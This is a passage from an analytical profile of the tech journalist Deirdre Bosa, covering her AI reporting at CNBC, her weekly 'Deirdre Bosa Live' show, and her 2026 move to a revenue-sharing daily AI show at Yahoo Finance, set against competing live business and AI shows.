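The subject became more prominent in 2026. On 12 February TechCheck covered Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that supported more AI regulation. CNBC named no presenter for that episode, but it named Bosa for a 40-minute one on 3 March, "AI is taking over and there are no guardrails". According to the publicity summary, she goes "inside the market meltdown, the political fight". The summary also claims that AI companies were abandoning their own safety promises while insiders left, and mentions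 the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. This is the strongest language about AI risk attached to her work at CNBC, but she may not have written the title or the summary.

The title also overstates the case. Her guest, the New York state legislator Alex Bores, had written a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which had passed but was not yet in force. CNBC called it the first major AI safety law in the country, which is debatable, since California's governor had signed a similar one about three months before New York's did. The title could fairly have said that AI was moving faster than the rules. Still, she gave a long programme to a lawmaker who wanted to restrain the industry, when most of her known guests on AI had a commercial interest in it.

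Even less information is available about jobs. An episode of 27 January 2026 connected layoffs at Amazon and Pinterest with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company would "dramatically slow down" its hiring. CNBC did not name a presenter, and its summary lists the implications for technology workers as a topic without describing them.

Bosa also discussed AI at industry events. The speaker page for HumanX, an AI conference, lists her for a main-stage session in 2026 with Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, on how the company planned "to bring AI to every team". Business journalists often host such sessions without agreeing with the guest, and the organisers framed this one around what Databricks could do for its customers, so it is weak evidence of Bosa's own views.

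## Leaving CNBC for a daily AI show at Yahoo Finance

On 7 August 2026 Roush reported that Bosa would leave CNBC at the end of the month to start a show about artificial intelligence. The report didn't name a new employer or quote her. In early September the news site Axios still described the project as "her own daily live video show" in *The Information bets bigger on video with new AI show*. Yahoo Finance's part in it became public on 8 September, and "Deirdre Bosa Live" premiered on 9 November.

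Bosa does not appear to have published a farewell statement. The best evidence of her reasons is her interview in Axios' *Deirdre Bosa partners with Yahoo Finance on new AI live show* (2026), where she said Yahoo had "the appetite and intention to build new" products. She did not discuss leaving CNBC, so the remark is hardly a complaint about the network. The move gave her a programme of her own, which she had lacked since CNBC ended TechCheck's daily hour in February 2023.

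### The first "Deirdre Bosa Live"

Bosa had already used the title for a weekly show she started at the end of May 2025, while still at CNBC. "Deirdre Bosa Live" went out on Thursdays at noon in California, an hour before the US market closed. Its podcast feed, Launch Live Now's *Deirdre Bosa Live*, has eight episodes. CNBC's name is not on the feed, and the network's role is unclear. A second listing, Launch Live Now's *Deirdre Bosa Live* (2025), dates five of the episodes between 5 June and 10 July and lists their lengths as 45 to 54 minutes. Two more followed in September.

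The first episode was about Nvidia's latest results. According to its first-person description, Bosa explained two forces that would shape the company's future. American export controls were "fueling a rise in China's homegrown AI stack", the chips and software that AI runs on, and demand for chips was shifting from companies training AI models to people using them.

The first point is one of the few judgements on AI policy attributed to Bosa, and it covers only one side of the argument. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, but they also limit those companies' computing power in the meantime, which is why Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Bosa returned to the subject in September 2025 with an item on a "good enough" chip from Alibaba. TechCheck's January 2026 episode on Chinese hardware made a similar case, so it may well have been hers too.

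She also covered regulation. The episode of 5 June 2025 was about a clause in a budget bill before Congress that would have stopped American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei had publicly opposed it. In the episode's description, he is "sounding the alarm" and the clause is "hidden". The second word was an exaggeration by then, since the House of Representatives had passed the bill two weeks earlier and the press had written about the clause at length. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to one. The description doesn't include Bosa's opinion, and it lists the clause between a rise in chip shares and a fall in Tesla's.

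Her guest that day was Amjad Masad of Replit, who talked about vibe coding and the risk of "vibe hacking", in which people with little skill use AI tools to write malicious software. Bosa tried vibe coding herself for CNBC eight months later.

The show followed share prices closely, and its view of a company could change within a week. In the first September episode, Bosa asked whether Google and Apple were "really the new leaders of the AI rally". A week later, after presenting its new iPhones, Apple had gone from "last month's darling to this week's disappointment". Very little about Apple's AI can have changed in that time. A programme that airs every day at the closing bell will be under more pressure to find meaning in each day's prices.

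### What Yahoo Finance supplies

Bosa told Axios that she could make a daily AI show from her basement and gradually attract viewers. The weekly show had given her some idea of what that would involve. Yahoo Finance instead offered her a dedicated staff and a new studio in San Francisco, and it sells the show's advertising. Jasmine Wu, one of the producers of Bosa's 2025 report on DeepSeek, joined as a producer.

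The staff may matter most, because a daily hour is about five times as much television as she was making in 2025. Some of the weekly episodes had four guests. At that rate, a daily show would need 20 guests a week, and staff would have to find them, prepare the questions and cut the recordings into clips.

Yahoo Finance also distributes the show, streaming it on its own site and app, on YouTube, and on free ad-supported streaming television (FAST) channels, which run on a schedule like ordinary television.

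Bosa confirmed that she and Yahoo share the revenue, but neither has disclosed the terms. How good the deal is for her depends on her percentage and on whether it is calculated before or after costs. In a hypothetical case where the show earns $1 million a year from advertising and costs $600,000 to make, a half share would be $500,000 before costs or $200,000 after them. It isn't known whether she has a guaranteed minimum payment, which would protect her if the advertising sold badly.

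The argument for joining Yahoo rests on its reach. Bosa pointed to the more than 100 million readers and retail investors (people investing their own money) who, according to Yahoo Finance, visit the site each month. Any of them might come across her show, but many are presumably there to check a share price, so its audience could be far smaller than the site's traffic. For illustration, if one visitor in a thousand watched a single episode a month, the show would have 100,000 viewers over the month and fewer than 5,000 for a typical episode.

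Even so, a small share of 100 million is a better start than a new channel gets. Sean Mills, who runs content at Yahoo Finance, described the company's job as building "scaffolding" around people like Bosa. He also said advertisers liked shows built on a personality because they wanted more ways to integrate with creators and video.

The revenue share deserves some caution because Bosa earns more when Yahoo sells more advertising on her programme, and AI companies are obvious advertisers for a programme about AI. CNBC also relies partly on advertising, but its sales department normally separates advertisers from an anchor's pay. There is no sign that Bosa's arrangement has affected an interview. Publishing the rules on sponsorship would help viewers judge for themselves.

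Bosa also depends on Yahoo because it controls where the show appears on its site and how hard its sales staff work on it. Neither side has said who would keep the recordings or the YouTube audience if they parted, although Bosa brought the show's title with her.

Axios called the deal a new model for independent journalists, who could build their own brands while using a larger outlet's sales support and distribution. Podcast hosts have long shared advertising income with the companies that distribute them, but such a deal is more unusual for someone leaving a business television network, where anchors are generally employees.

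Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, also left his employer that year, but to start a media company with Casey Newton, his co-host on the podcast Hard Fork. Roose announced in *Leaving The Times* that the company and a new show would be "under our own shingle". They would own what they built, but would have to find the staff and advertisers that Yahoo found for Bosa. Newton was keeping his newsletter, Platformer, and Roose had a book to work on, so neither relied on the new show alone.

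The two projects also promised different coverage. Roose wanted a company that was "clear-eyed about the capabilities and risks of powerful AI systems". Bosa's show was to cover how AI was changing markets, jobs and the economy, which Axios described as critical to Yahoo Finance's users. Risk wasn't listed as a separate topic, though it could come up under any of these.

### Competing with other live shows

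Yahoo Finance was rebuilding its whole schedule around presenters. Roush (2026) described the changes on 21 September in *Yahoo Finance revamps morning show lineup*. "The 8:30", with three hosts, replaced the first show, "Morning Brief", and the executive editor, Brian Sozzi, got a half-hour show, "Sozzi Unleashed". "Market Hang" would be an unscripted lunchtime conversation among a changing group of guests. "People are engaging with business news in more dynamic and personal ways," Mills said in a statement. Bosa's hour fitted that plan, though it was the only one of these shows with an announced revenue share.

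The Information, a subscription news site about technology, also started a daily live show, called TITV, in 2025. According to Axios, by September 2026 the show had run more than 1,000 interviews and the company had gained over 1.2 million followers on social media. The Information charges for its reporting but not for its video, so TITV can be worth making if it persuades enough viewers to subscribe. Bosa's show, as she and Yahoo have described it, depends on advertising.

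On 14 September The Information added "AI Deep Dive", a weekly programme in which its reporter Rocket Drew discusses hard technical problems in AI, such as robotics. This is closer to Bosa's subject, though she approaches it from the market rather than the technology. The consulting firm EY sponsored his whole first season before it began, which suggests that advertisers would pay for AI programmes without knowing how many people would watch.

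Some competitors have a financial interest in the companies they discuss. The New York Stock Exchange, which earns fees from the companies listed on it, has broadcast a weekday morning show since 2024. MTS Live, which runs on the social network X, has funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in many AI start-ups.

Bosa told Axios that live digital shows build a stronger community because journalists can hear from the audience in real time and use the responses in the programme. TechCheck had tried something similar with its slot for viewers' comments. Many viewers may not take part, though. Most of TITV's viewing comes from clips on social media, and someone who watches a clip the next morning can't put a question to the guest. If Bosa's show draws a similar audience, a count of live viewers would miss most of it.

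### On air from 9 November

The show premiered a little late. In early September Yahoo had promised it for the autumn, and two weeks later Roush said it would start in October.

The show airs from 4 to 5 p.m. in New York, which is 1 to 2 p.m. in San Francisco. Many large technology companies publish their quarterly results within minutes of the market closing, so Bosa can go through the figures live while investors are still interpreting them. The time slot is crowded. In 2023, CNBC moved Jon Fortt, her former co-anchor, to its own 4 p.m. programme.

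Yahoo's description of the guests changed before the launch. In September it had promised interviews with researchers, policymakers, investors and founders. By the day of the premiere, according to Roush, the guests were to be "the executives, investors, and founders" behind important changes in AI and business.

This may have been careless copywriting, but the later list describes the guests on Bosa's weekly show well. The titles and descriptions of those eight episodes identify 14 guests. Eight ran or worked for companies such as Replit, Box and Databricks, and the other six were investors or financial analysts. None was a policymaker, and none appeared mainly as a researcher, although Ali Ghodsi of Databricks, who appeared twice, had been an academic computer scientist.

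A daily show makes it harder to book guests other than executives and investors. Those two groups gain from appearing on a programme that investors watch, and they will often come at short notice. A legislator or a scientist has less reason to appear and may have nothing to say about that afternoon's prices. Bosa can fill a programme with such a guest, as she did at CNBC with the New York legislator Alex Bores. If she seldom does so at Yahoo, most of the people answering her questions about AI's dangers will be people who make money from AI.

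The launch coverage ends on the day of the premiere and includes no guest names, viewing figures or reviews, so it isn't enough to tell how the show has developed. Bosa's remarks about the programme, all from September, concerned its business side: Yahoo's reach, the revenue share and the advantages of live video. She did not say how she would handle AI safety or regulation.
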